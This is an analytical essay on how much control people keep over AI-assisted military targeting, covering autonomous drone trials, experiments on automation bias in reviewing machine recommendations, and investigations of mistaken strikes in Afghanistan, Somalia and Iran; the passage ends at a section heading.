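In terminal guidance, as James Andreasen describes it in a Modern War Institute article, software tracks a target or aim point that a person has marked on the video. The pilot has less to correct, and the attack can continue even if the pilot loses video or control. In principle, the software can follow the object without identifying it.

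Jamming makes it attractive to let software guide the drone's final approach. Jajcay's team lost 31 percent of its missions to jamming. If software had saved half of those missions and all of the saved ones had hit, the success rate would have risen from 43 to 58.5 percent, and the team would have needed 1.7 missions per hit instead of 2.3. The real gain would be smaller, because jammers also stop drones long before the final approach.

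Auterion, an American company that sells such a system, reported a 100 percent hit rate in tests, according to The Decoder's *Auterion presents autonomous drone chip Skynode S for combat use*. Andreasen, however, reports that experienced pilots in Ukraine frequently fly the final attack by hand because they destroy more targets that way. They can adjust the aim point, follow a vehicle that moves or slips partly behind cover, and notice when the software has fixed on the wrong thing. Volkov told CEPA that trees confuse the software and that it sometimes mistakes a glinting puddle for a vehicle, so operators have to double-check.

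Both men were talking about skilled crews. In an army short of pilots, the software may fly better than the beginners. Andreasen also expects the balance to change as the technology improves.

An operator can check the software's target only while the video still arrives, but the software is most useful after the link has failed, when nobody can see that it has switched from a truck to a puddle. Nobody can call back an artillery shell during its half-minute flight either, whereas a drone on its final approach may be only seconds from impact. As long as the software stays on the chosen object, terminal guidance leaves a person with about as much control as an artillery observer has, and perhaps a little more.

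Pilots can avoid jamming without letting the drone strike by itself. A drone that trails an optical fibre has no radio link to jam, so its pilot can watch and steer until the end of the flight. CEPA reports that these simpler drones still dominate the battlefield.

### Where the person stands

Once software can fly the attack, one person can direct several drones, and armies and companies have tried different roles for that person. At Camp Blanding in Florida on 13 January 2026, one operator commanded three drones that destroyed three targets, according to the manufacturer's announcement in Prus (2026), *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test*. The operator assigned the objectives and authorised the attacks, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. In a British trial in Wales, which the Telegraph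 covered, eight small drones took off by themselves and tracked a mock armoured column, then made a simulated attack after a human operator gave permission.

In some Ukrainian attacks, the operator has a smaller role, marking an area while the drones coordinate the timing and method with each other, according to The Decoder's *Ukraine now uses AI-controlled drone swarms against Russian targets in military operations*. TechSpot reported that in a closed test in California by the company Scout AI, a person entered a command, and the software planned the mission, found the target and destroyed it. But Andreasen writes that systems that search, select and attack on their own remain uncommon, and most examples are trials.

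### Five minutes on a Swedish range

One of these trials was in Sweden in January 2026, at a demonstration by BAE Systems Bofors, the Swedish arm of the British weapons company. It used a cheap loitering munition, a drone that searches or circles until it finds something to attack. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle above the other objects, flew to it and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds. TecnoAndroid's *Scaleout Systems* reports that a pilot stood by and could have intervened, but didn't.

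Before the strike, people set the mission's parameters, including which kind of vehicle had the highest value, and someone pressed a button to start. The headline of Amir (2026), *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, also mentions a human-drawn map, which presumably set the search area.

Scaleout, the Swedish company that makes the software, writes in *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* that the drone selects targets "based on mission requirements and real-time environmental data", but doesn't say who sets those requirements.

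*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (Scaleout, 2026) gives more detail about a strike demonstration at Karlskoga, though Tom's Hardware treats this as a separate test. People set the criteria there too, but the software kept a ranked list of what it had found and could switch to a more important target without human approval. Scaleout reports that the drone located targets to within one or two metres, but acknowledges that heavy fog made recognition difficult. It does not say how often the software mislabelled objects, so a buyer could not tell how often the drone would go after the wrong one.

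The January trial split the three decisions roughly like this:

| Decision | What people fixed beforehand | What software settled in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Target determination | Which kinds of vehicle counted as targets | Whether this object was one of them |
| Whether to attack it (the old call for fire) | Which kind mattered most | Which object ranked highest |
| Clearance of fires | The place and the starting time | Apparently nothing |

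### Does setting limits count as deciding?

One view is that people made the decision in Sweden, only earlier. They chose the area, the class of target and the time, and the software carried out their choice. Its supporters can point out that armies already accept something similar with guns. When Russian crews shell a wood because they suspect that a drone team is in it, a commander has chosen to hit the wood without anyone having seen the team. A drone that attacked only military vehicles in that wood would be more selective than the shells.

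The opposing view is that determining a target means judging a specific object at the time of the strike. Digital Trends' *Autonomous AI drones are now killing humans, and there’s no going back* takes this view, arguing that fully autonomous targeting removes the human from the final selection. A rule about engineering vehicles can't establish that the vehicle on camera belongs to the enemy, or that its crew isn't trying to surrender. If nobody looks at the object, the software's label replaces a person's judgement.

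The first view fits the Swedish trial quite well. The mission lasted about five minutes on a range where the organisers could control what was present. Very little could have happened after someone pressed the button that would have changed their minds. But a real battlefield offers no such control. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistakes 2 percent of harmless vehicles for its target, and that one harmless vehicle a minute enters the search area. If *n* of them pass, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.98ⁿ:

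| Search | Harmless vehicles | Chance of at least one wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Any length, on an empty range | 0 | 0% |
| 5 minutes, beside a road | 5 | 10% |
| 50 minutes, beside a road | 50 | 64% |

People chose the same class of target in every row, but their limits on place and time make an enormous difference. This supports the idea that such limits are real decisions. To set them sensibly, people need to know roughly how much traffic to expect and how often the software is wrong there. Andreas Hellander, Scaleout's chief executive, acknowledges in TecnoAndroid's article that a model trained in a desert won't work well in a city.

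The view that people handed over the judgement fits the flight itself better. During those five minutes, software identified a particular shape as an armoured engineering vehicle and selected it for attack. The pilot may have been a check on this, a role known as a human on the loop. The search ended about 120 seconds before the mission did, so someone watching the video could have seen which vehicle the software had picked and stopped the attack. But no published account establishes whether the pilot could see the ranking or had orders to check it.

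The drone probably also had time to ask for permission. Human judgement takes only two minutes in total in the illustrative artillery mission, and the British trial included a request for permission. Leaving out the request was meant to show that the drone could finish the mission if jamming cut the link. But jamming would also prevent the pilot from stopping the attack, so the best safeguard in the trial would be missing in the conditions the drone is meant for.

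Setting limits in advance is a decision that can settle most of what a call for fire and clearance used to. It settles target determination only if practically everything in the area that matches the description is a lawful target and remains one until the drone arrives. The organisers of a trial can ensure these conditions, but a commander usually has to guess whether they will hold. Governments still disagree on whether such a guess is enough.

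Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition from the late twentieth century, comes closer to meeting the condition outside a range. It circles over an area and dives on a radar that is transmitting. Few civilian objects emit the signal of an air defence radar, so the signal largely identifies the object. It can't show whose radar it is if both armies use the same type, or whether an apartment block is next to it. Identifying military vehicles by camera is much harder, because civilians drive trucks too.

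### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that its operators had sent it towards the station and let its software choose a target there, most likely propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The drone hit a wall before it got there, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), citing the New York Times investigation.

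The account of what the software did comes from one side in the war, but it is based on physical evidence, including code that officials say lists the types of objects the drone could recognise. Ukraine has also tested fully autonomous drones against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister told the Times that the tests had killed no civilians.

If the investigators are right, the most dangerous choice in Zaporizhzhia was a person's decision to target a petrol station in a city, where there were likely to be civilians. The software's choice of the tanks may have made little difference to who died, because the drone hit a wall and never reached them. A pilot could have hit the same wall, but a pilot with a working video link might also have seen people near the station and turned away. The drones investigators recovered had no communication antennas,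 so probably nobody could have done this after launch.

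## What experiments show about people who check machine recommendations

The standby pilot in the Swedish trial could have stopped the drone, but only after noticing that something was wrong. A soldier at Project Shrike's accept-or-reject screen is in a similar position. The soldier determines the target only to the extent that he or she rejects the software's wrong proposals more often than its correct ones. Someone who accepts 98 of every 100 correct proposals and 95 of every 100 wrong ones leaves nearly every decision to the software.

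### What a check is worth

If software is wrong in 5 of every 100 proposals, a reviewer who catches half of the errors leaves 2.5, while one who catches a tenth leaves 4.5, almost as many as with no review. There is a human in the loop in both cases, but the value of the check depends on how many errors that person detects.

Reviewers also reject some proposals that are right. In this illustration, the more sceptical reviewer does so more often:

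| Reviewer | Wrong proposals accepted | Right proposals rejected | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Catches a tenth of errors, rejects 1% of right proposals | 4.5 | 0.95 | 5.45 |
| Catches half of errors, rejects 5% of right proposals | 2.5 | 4.75 | 7.25 |

The sceptical reviewer makes the most mistakes overall but attacks half as many wrong targets. An army may well prefer her if her other mistakes are mostly failures to attack enemy trucks. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference, because it counts a missed ammunition truck and a farmer killed by mistake as one error each.

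A civilian experiment came close to this calculation. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, roughly 160 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same face, with help from a system that was right 95 percent of the time. On average, they did no better with its help than the system did alone. Only 37 people beat it, and 15 of them made no mistakes. Another eight caught both of the system's errors but also overruled it twice when it was right, so they scored the same as if they had always agreed with it. Those who at least matched the system had also done better without help, getting 85.7 percent right against 79.2 percent for the others.

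Matching faces is a fairly good stand-in for comparing a label with a picture, but participants in the experiment did not have to judge who a truck belonged to or worry about the consequences of a mistake.

### Advice that nobody could check

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 people in a laboratory and another 423 online. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with one for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried and say how confident they were.

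A robot then gave its opinion, which was random, although participants didn't know this. They could change their answers before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and the researchers had reminded everyone that mistakes could kill children.

People's first identifications were right 72.1 percent of the time in the laboratory and 65.0 percent online. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answers in 58.3 percent of cases in the laboratory and 67.3 percent online. Accuracy after a disagreement fell to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and to 41.3 percent online, where it was worse than chance. There were only two possible answers, so the robot was wrong whenever it contradicted a right one, and most of its disagreements were therefore wrong.

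People who were unsure changed their answer more often. In the laboratory, those who changed their answer had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept it. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants changed their answer in 67.9 percent of disagreements with a talkative humanoid and in 65.1 percent of those with a plain machine that showed its verdict in a text box, which looks much more like military software.

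Holbrook and colleagues warn that the task bears no resemblance to real military target identification. A more important limit is that the image contained no clue to the right answer when it reappeared. Participants had only their memory and could not check the robot's answer, whereas a soldier who sees a tractor labelled as a tank can look again. The results are most relevant when looking again does not help. For example, a picture often can't establish whose truck it is, and a soldier who is unsure may defer to the software just as readily.

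### Aircraft in ten seconds

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether each of ten aircraft was friendly or hostile, using the shape of its wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds. In most rounds they then received advice they could check, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

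People changed their answers in 23 percent of cases. They switched somewhat more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and better-hidden features, so the effect of time pressure alone is unclear. A moderate background in AI seemed to make people more willing to follow its advice. Their estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for people with the least background and 16 percent for those with the most.

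These figures measure reliance on advice, which isn't always a bias, because a changed answer may be an improvement. Participants had identified only about 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice.

The best newer evidence comes from *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026). The researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to find the right answer, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 percent of trials and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages are out of all trials in these rounds, including ones where the AI's advice was right. When the advice was wrong,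 the adjusted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

The cadets were better at recognising aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice compared with 52 percent for the civilians. A difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching about AI, may explain the result. But background in AI made no detectable difference to how often people followed wrong advice, so any benefit may have come from something else, such as general military training or a greater wish to do well.

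The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but this figure is doubtful and may not show widespread distrust. According to the paper, the analysis covers only trials in which the AI contradicted the first answer. However, the paper counts 516 such trials, almost as many as the total expected whether or not the AI contradicted the first answer. That total is about 524, based on 236 cadets, each with five easier aircraft and AI advice for about four in every nine. The analysis therefore seems to include people who kept a correct answer because the AI agreed with it.

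If so, the same problem affects the rates for wrong advice, but there it probably makes the cadets' advantage look smaller than it is. Their first answers were right more often, so wrong advice contradicted them more often and gave them more chances to switch to a wrong answer.

The experiment also probably made the human check look more reliable than it would be with Shrike, because the cadets had to name the aircraft before they saw any advice. A soldier who opens a finished proposal on Shrike's screen sees the label first. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when software misses a target and gives no advice. It is good evidence that young soldiers can resist a wrong answer about a visible object, but weak evidence that they will do so after 200 proposals.

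### Too many objects and too little sleep

*Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports an experiment on workload in which participants used a decision tree to classify objects as hostile or not, in 24 two-minute rounds. Their results fit fairly well with a simple model in which a person needs 12 seconds per object, so finishes ten in a round and answers at random for any beyond the tenth.

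With 20 objects, the model produces ten real judgements and ten random guesses, about five of which are wrong. The earlier queue model assumed that unchecked proposals would wait until somebody reached them, but with a human on the loop, the proposed attacks would go ahead unchecked.

Fatigue may impair people's ability to judge their own accuracy more than their ability to detect threats. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a task that resembles aided target recognition, in which software pointed out possible underwater threats. When participants were alert, the cues did not help them detect or classify threats. When they were tired, their detection with the cues did not get worse, but they became more confident in their false alarms.

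A reviewer who knows she is unsure may ask for another camera angle, but one who is confidently wrong will press "accept". An observer at the end of a long night is likely to be tired, so their confidence rating would be a poor guide to which requests need a second opinion.

### Trust on paper and in practice

According to Kahn and colleagues, earlier work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow found that some military respondents trusted AI in principle but held conservative views on how armies should use and supervise it. The West Point cadets were similarly cautious, and more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people. Among the civilians, the share who agreed was 26.6 percentage points larger than the share who disagreed.

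But such answers reveal little about what people do at a screen. The cadets' overall trust score was slightly higher than the civilians', 0.61 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. Trust scores also did not predict which participants would follow wrong advice. Surveys are therefore much less useful for estimating how many errors officers will catch than for finding out whether they will accept a new system.

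People may also be more willing to leave some questions to a machine than others. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military moral dilemmas, participants received advice from a robot or a human. Several doubted that a program could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot blindly, though people may not notice or admit doing so.

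The participants in the drone simulation were also less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies. Yet they deferred to the machine in most disagreements about what the image had shown. People may therefore be more careful about the moral question than the factual one. For example, a soldier could accept without much thought that a vehicle is an ammunition truck, then think hard about whether it is worth attacking in a village.

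### Ten plans in eight seconds

The US Air Force's DASH experiments tested human-machine teams on a different kind of recommendation. They covered air operations rather than artillery, and most of the recommendations were plans for dealing with a target that somebody had already identified. The nearest equivalent in a fire mission is choosing which gun should fire. The experiments therefore can't show whether a person would notice that the target is wrong, but they show what happens when software produces options much faster than people can.

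| Experiment in 2025 | Task | Machine time | Human time | Quality of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer | Match a weapon to a target | About 8 seconds | About 16 minutes | Machines on a par with people |
| DASH 3, September | Plan an operation, including routes, fuel and risk | Under a minute | About 19 minutes | Best machine 97% viable, people 48% |

In the first experiment, average decision time fell by a factor of seven, according to Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist quoted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools*.

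For the second experiment, software developers watched crews work without machines, then built tools for them in two weeks. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. A person who spent thirty seconds on each solution would need more than 50 hours to read one company's output.

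Many of the plans also had faults. In one case, 70 percent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment could have raised this to over 90 percent. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that software might, for example, choose an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloudy skies. He expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

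The eight seconds do not include that check. Claude compared ten machine plans with three human ones. If an officer needed three minutes to examine each machine plan, checking all ten would take half an hour, longer than the crews took to make their own. But the officer can stop at the first sound plan. If 70 percent are sound, the officer would examine 1.4 plans on average (1 ÷ 0.7), which would take a little over four minutes. The machine still saves most of the time, provided that the officer can recognise errors such as choosing an infrared weapon on a cloudy day.

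The most impressive result is the 97 percent that DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management* reports from the third experiment. But this compares the best machine system with typical human performance. It is unclear how the judges decided that a plan was viable, and it is odd that trained operators failed more than half the time. The organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), but the simulation did not fully include weather, and people added closed airfields and delays by hand. The 97 percent is therefore weak evidence that developers had fixed the kind of mistake that Claude described.

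First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, called some of the plans about "80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. Completing a plan is a more useful role for a person than accepting or rejecting one, because the operator has to work through it. Frost told Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams would be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. That is possible, but most of the people who matched faces did no better than the system helping them.

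The Air Force has since combined several such tools in one experiment, held in Las Vegas in May 2026 (DefenseScoop, 2026). *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) reports that early results again suggested faster decisions, but researchers were still analyzing the data. At a later event, researchers also measured how hard the operators were working (ExecutiveGov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). These measurements could help show whether the tools leave people more time for checking or just give them more to check.

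### Making the check better

Training is the remedy armies mention most readily. The West Point study's results are encouraging, but it compared two groups of people who differed in many ways. A proper test would give the training to a randomly chosen half of a group of soldiers, then show both halves the same mixture of right and wrong proposals.

Training can also teach people to trust the wrong signal. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described an adviser as thoroughly tested as when they described it as still in training. Kahn and colleagues regard this as good calibration, since people should consider real test results when deciding how far to rely on a tool. In the experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the description carried no information. A soldier whose commander says that new software has passed extensive tests may likewise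 rely on it more, even if all the tests took place on a range with one wreck.

Another remedy is to make people judge for themselves before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on planning healthy meals, in which measures that forced people to think more analytically reduced their overreliance on AI. For decisions about using force, Holbrook and colleagues suggest a period of deliberation before the advice appears, or showing advice only on request. But all the participants in their own research gave an answer first, and still abandoned it most of the times the robot disagreed. No group saw the robot's answer first, so even more people might have followed it if they had. Judging first probably helps when people can see enough to be confident in their judgement.

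For aided target recognition, software could draw a box around an object and hide the label until the soldier has named it. This would add a few seconds per object, but observers would keep some of the practice they need to maintain their skill. It would also record how often the soldier's label differed from the software's. None of these experiments tested this design.

A reviewer also needs evidence to check the recommendation against. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to question the output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can instead increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A second camera angle or the last ten minutes of video would therefore probably help a soldier more than a sentence from the software about why the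 object looks like a tank, because the soldier could use the footage to show that the software was wrong.

Improving the software can make people worse at checking it. An earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues also cite, found that people made more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose that developers cut the software's errors from 5 in 100 to 2, and that the soldier checking it, who now rarely sees an error, catches a tenth of them instead of half. The errors that get through fall from 2.5 per 100 to 1.8, a drop of only 28 percent, even though the software makes 60 percent fewer errors.

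Test cases might keep the reviewer alert. The software would occasionally show a proposal that its operators know is false, then tell the reviewer whether he caught it. Airport security does something similar by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags. The military experiments described here did not try this method, which would show reviewers errors more often and let the army measure how many they catch.

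Test cases would also take up reviewers' time. If one follows every 20 real proposals, a reviewer who receives 1.8 real proposals a minute would have 1.89 to check, which raises the average delay in the earlier queue example from five minutes to about nine. It would take 300 test cases, or about 56 hours at the screen, to show that a reviewer accepts fewer than 1 percent of false proposals, so an army might do better to run most of the tests in training or pool the results of many reviewers. The software would also have to stop an accepted test case before it reached the guns.

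## What investigations of mistaken strikes show

Hidden test cases can measure a reviewer's accuracy because somebody knows the right answers in advance. After a real strike, investigators have to work out the answer from recordings, wreckage and interviews. They usually investigate because the harm was too serious to ignore, so their findings can't show how often people make mistakes, but they can show how a mistake got past the people who were supposed to stop it.

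### Three vehicles in Uruzgan

On 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were in the village of Khod in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A crew at an air force base in Nevada, flying a large drone called a Predator, spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles from the soldiers, according to *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians* in the Lawrence Journal-World. Commanders thought the vehicles were carrying fighters coming to join the battle. The ground commander ordered an air strike, and US helicopters fired on the vehicles. Major General Timothy McHale, who led the US military's investigation, concluded that the vehicles had been carrying more than 30 civilians, according to the official summary on DVIDS. The attack killed up to 23 people, according to *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) in the Los Angeles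 Times.

Much as in a drone-observed fire mission, the Predator crew did the observer's job and the ground commander relied on its description. None of these accounts mentions recognition software.

Two children were visible among the vehicles before the attack, but the crew "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians, according to a Stars and Stripes report on the investigation. More video might not have helped, because the crew discounted the evidence it already had.

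McHale also blamed the commanders' own analysis, according to CTV News, and a US Air Force statement (2010) listed problems with communication, experience and decision-making on the ground and in the air. The commander, who was meant to be a second check on the crew, was seven miles away and could mainly compare their description with what he already knew. A convoy approaching during a battle fitted the idea of enemy reinforcements.

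At 5:31 that morning, the commander of an AC-130 gunship warned that he was short of fuel and could stay only five more minutes unless he had a target to attack, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay that reconstructs the events. Helicopters eventually carried out the attack, so the warning doesn't explain the strike, but it shows that the limits of an army's own equipment can create pressure to decide, regardless of who is in the vehicles.

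Soldiers discovered the mistake quickly because they went to the vehicles and found women and children there. The next day, the NATO-led force's statement *Strike under investigation in Uruzgan* (ISAF Joint Command, 2010) announced an investigation but still described the people in the convoy as suspected insurgents. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander, later punished six US officers.

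### More strikes and new software in Somalia

Software that points out things people overlook could in principle prevent some of these mistakes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by the British monitoring group Airwars with The Intercept, looked for signs of this in Somalia. It found that civilian harm increased after the US military introduced Project Maven, its object-detection software, and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm.

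The study takes the software's arrival date, December 2017, from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so outsiders can compare the periods before and after it arrived, but they can't compare strikes that used it with strikes that didn't.

Other things changed at around the same time. The United States carried out 48 strikes in Somalia in Barack Obama's eight years as president and 219 in Donald Trump's first four, according to The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. That is an increase from 6 a year to about 55. The Trump White House had also approved looser rules of engagement. Suppose, with invented numbers of deaths, that each strike became safer:

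| | Strikes per year | Civilians killed per year | Civilians killed per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 3 | 0.5 |
| After | 55 | 11 | 0.2 |

Civilian deaths nearly quadruple, even though each strike kills fewer civilians on average. A rise in harm alone therefore does not show that the software caused it. But deaths per strike could make the software look better than it is. If Maven made some of the extra strikes possible by finding targets that people would have missed, it would have caused part of the rise, even if every strike was carried out more carefully than before.

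The number of deaths is also disputed. By early 2020, US Africa Command accepted that it had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia in more than a decade. Yet its own documents listed reports of at least 18 civilians killed or wounded in American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019, according to The Intercept (2020).

Both of the accepted deaths came from one strike near the town of El Buur in April 2018. The command first announced that it had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians, then admitted a year later that the dead included a woman and a child (The Intercept, 2019). A Pentagon investigation nevertheless found that the attack had followed standard procedures (The Intercept, 2023), which shows that a strike can pass a procedural review and still hit the wrong people. The strike came four months after Maven reached Somalia, but the timing is not evidence that anyone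 used Maven in the attack.

The study's more modest finding, that there is no evidence of less harm, is therefore more convincing. It weakens the claim that Maven made strikes in Somalia safer.

Shabibi also describes a case from Syria in which the software had a more specific role. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. Drawing on Manson's book, Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

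If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The detection could not show who was inside, and a more accurate recogniser would have pointed to the same vehicle. The commander still had to determine whether it was hostile in the middle of a raid.

### The school that US records did not show

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times and based largely on unnamed officials. KEYT reported that Iranian state media gave a higher count of 168 children and 14 adults.

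The school stood on land that had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, and the main US intelligence database still classified it as part of the base. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times (2026) that officers at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, created the coordinates from outdated data that the Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied. The missiles apparently hit where the officers aimed them, but the officers were wrong about what was there.

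Better information was available. Commercial satellite images show walls and entrances separating the school from the base by 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. A US analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial images, which show the walls and markings already there in about 2019, when that imagery would have been taken. Perhaps the image was older than reported, or staff looked at it and did not recognise a school. A newer photograph would have solved the first problem but perhaps not the second.

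The usual process includes intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, but they can all share the same mistake. If they start from a database entry that describes a school as a naval base, the lawyer can correctly advise that a naval base is a military target, the others can also do their work properly, and they can still approve the attack.

A civilian-harm team might have checked for civilians near the target, since mapping them was part of its work, but no such team reviewed the site. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. The officials also said that commanders had chosen not to involve the team in planning. The team's review was routine but not required, and it is unclear whether it would have caught the mistake.

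The officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first day of strikes left less time to finalise targets. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. The attack may have needed surprise and speed, but a school stays in place, so US forces could have compared the site with recent images weeks earlier. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 sites would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for a team of twenty.

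### How much of this was Maven's doing?

By 2026 Palantir's Maven Smart System not only marked objects in video but also combined more than 150 kinds of data and helped staff choose targets and weapons. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon used it this way against Iran, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that staff had entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and that the site emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

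Accounts differ on what went wrong when staff used the targeting software. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, and it is not clear why. This could be a form of automation bias, though here people trusted the absence of a warning. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), said that warnings to re-verify old intelligence did appear in the Pentagon's target-development platform, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

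Both accounts may be true if they concern different software or different people, but they would call for different remedies. The designers could add a warning if the staff had none. If people ignored repeated warnings, another one might do little, and the software would have to block a target until someone had checked it.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and that it has already caught some anomalies. This suggests a useful check was missing before, but not that the new function would have caught this mistake.

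The claims about Minab therefore rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| US missiles hit the school | Preliminary findings of the US investigation, through officials | Strong, though the government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The site had looked like a school for years | Commercial satellite images | Strong |
| US records still listed it as a military site | Officials, in several news reports | Fairly strong |
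| Maven helped choose targets in the campaign | Senior US officials | Strong |
| Maven recommended this site | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Plausible but unconfirmed |
| Staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | An allegation until the report appears |
| Software decided on the attack by itself | None | Unsupported |

The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* also makes the last point, and reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. As far as anyone has shown, humans had that authority at Minab, but the strike still hit the school.

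The US government has said little else. A senior official told Bloomberg that "the United States does not target civilians" and referred to the continuing investigation. Trump, who had earlier suggested Iran was to blame, told reporters in June "mistakes are made", according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*. In July he told Fox News he didn't think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

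In September, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. According to SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran*, this finding is a credible basis for further investigation, not a conviction, and the investigators cannot bring criminal cases themselves.

Central Command received the findings of its own investigation in April. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, though a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on. The findings were still secret on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Until the findings are published, the best account of AI's part comes from anonymous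 sources, who may want to shift the blame to the software, the staff cuts or another headquarters.

### An approval button in front of Congress

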